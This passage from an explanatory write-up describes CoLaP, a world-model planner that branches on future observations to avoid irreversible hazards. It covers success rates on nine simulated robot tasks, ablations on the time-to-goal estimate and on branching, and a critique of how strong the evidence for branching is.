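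Finally, CoLaP considers pairs of plans that begin with the same steps. It sorts the possible futures into two groups by what the agent would observe after those steps, and uses the better continuation for each group. As with quasi-option value, the gain comes from learning before choosing. In the example with the two doors, a plan that branches takes 12 steps on average, while a fixed plan that visits the switch takes 16 because the agent still has to guess.

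### Results on nine tasks

The researchers tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, with 200 attempts at each. Seven tasks include a hazard that a typical crossing triggers half the time. Once it is triggered, the agent can't reach the goal. To separate the effect of the hazard from other difficulties, they also ran a second planner with and without the hazard. This planner uses the same time estimate as CoLaP but only one predicted future.

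| Task | One future, no hazard | One future, with hazard | CoLaP, with hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past thin ice | 100% | 77.5% | 99.5% |
| Choosing between a cracked and a safe doorway | 100% | 57.5% | 83.5% |
| Moving an arm past a small hazard | 100% | 67.5% | 92% |
| Moving an arm past a larger hazard | 99.5% | 69% | 90.5% |
| Pushing a block that can fall into a pit | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% |
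| Pushing a block when the pusher can fall | 50.5% | 36% | 50.5% |
| Carrying a cube past a hole | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

On tasks where the hazard had greatly lowered the success rate, CoLaP recovered most of the loss. It didn't help with the cube or the block that could fall, where planning mostly failed even without a hazard. Policies trained to imitate recorded behaviour did better on all three tasks with a block or cube. Over all nine tasks, CoLaP succeeded 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for the world model's original planner and 58.1 percent for a planner that minimised CVaR.

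The estimate of time to the goal mattered most. On the four walking and arm tasks in the table, CoLaP averaged 91.4 percent. Replacing that estimate with the original distance measure lowered the average to 63.4 percent, and using a single future lowered it to 70.1 percent. Removing branching lowered it only to 88.9 percent, because falls in these tasks come without warning. Without branching, a symmetric estimate averaged 61.1 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for the asymmetric one. Giving the single-future planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans hardly helped, except on the ice.

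The evidence for branching is weaker than the main comparison suggests. In that comparison, CoLaP scores 6.8 points higher than a version without branching, and both reportedly used eight futures. But on the four walking and arm tasks, the scores listed for the version without branching match its 32-future scores in the supplement, which are lower than its eight-future scores. Using the eight-future scores would reduce the lead to about 3 points.

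Branching should matter most in the task with the locked door. With a perfect simulator, branching raised success from 59 to 87 percent, and the agent visited the switch in 73.5 percent of attempts, compared with none without branching. With the learned world model, CoLaP reached only 71 percent. A planner without branching, which generated different futures by randomly switching off parts of the network, reached 68.5 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Branching therefore seems to work when the predictions are good, and the learned model's predictions may not yet be good enough.

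CoLaP also needs many recorded disasters. In the task with the larger hazard, the arm broke in 21.6 percent of the recorded episodes. The researchers used the simulator's position records to find dangerous moments, then drew half of the training examples for the part that generates possible futures from those moments. A robot outside a simulator might not have such records. The time estimate also depends on which journeys were recorded, so it can make a possible return look impossible if no recording includes it.
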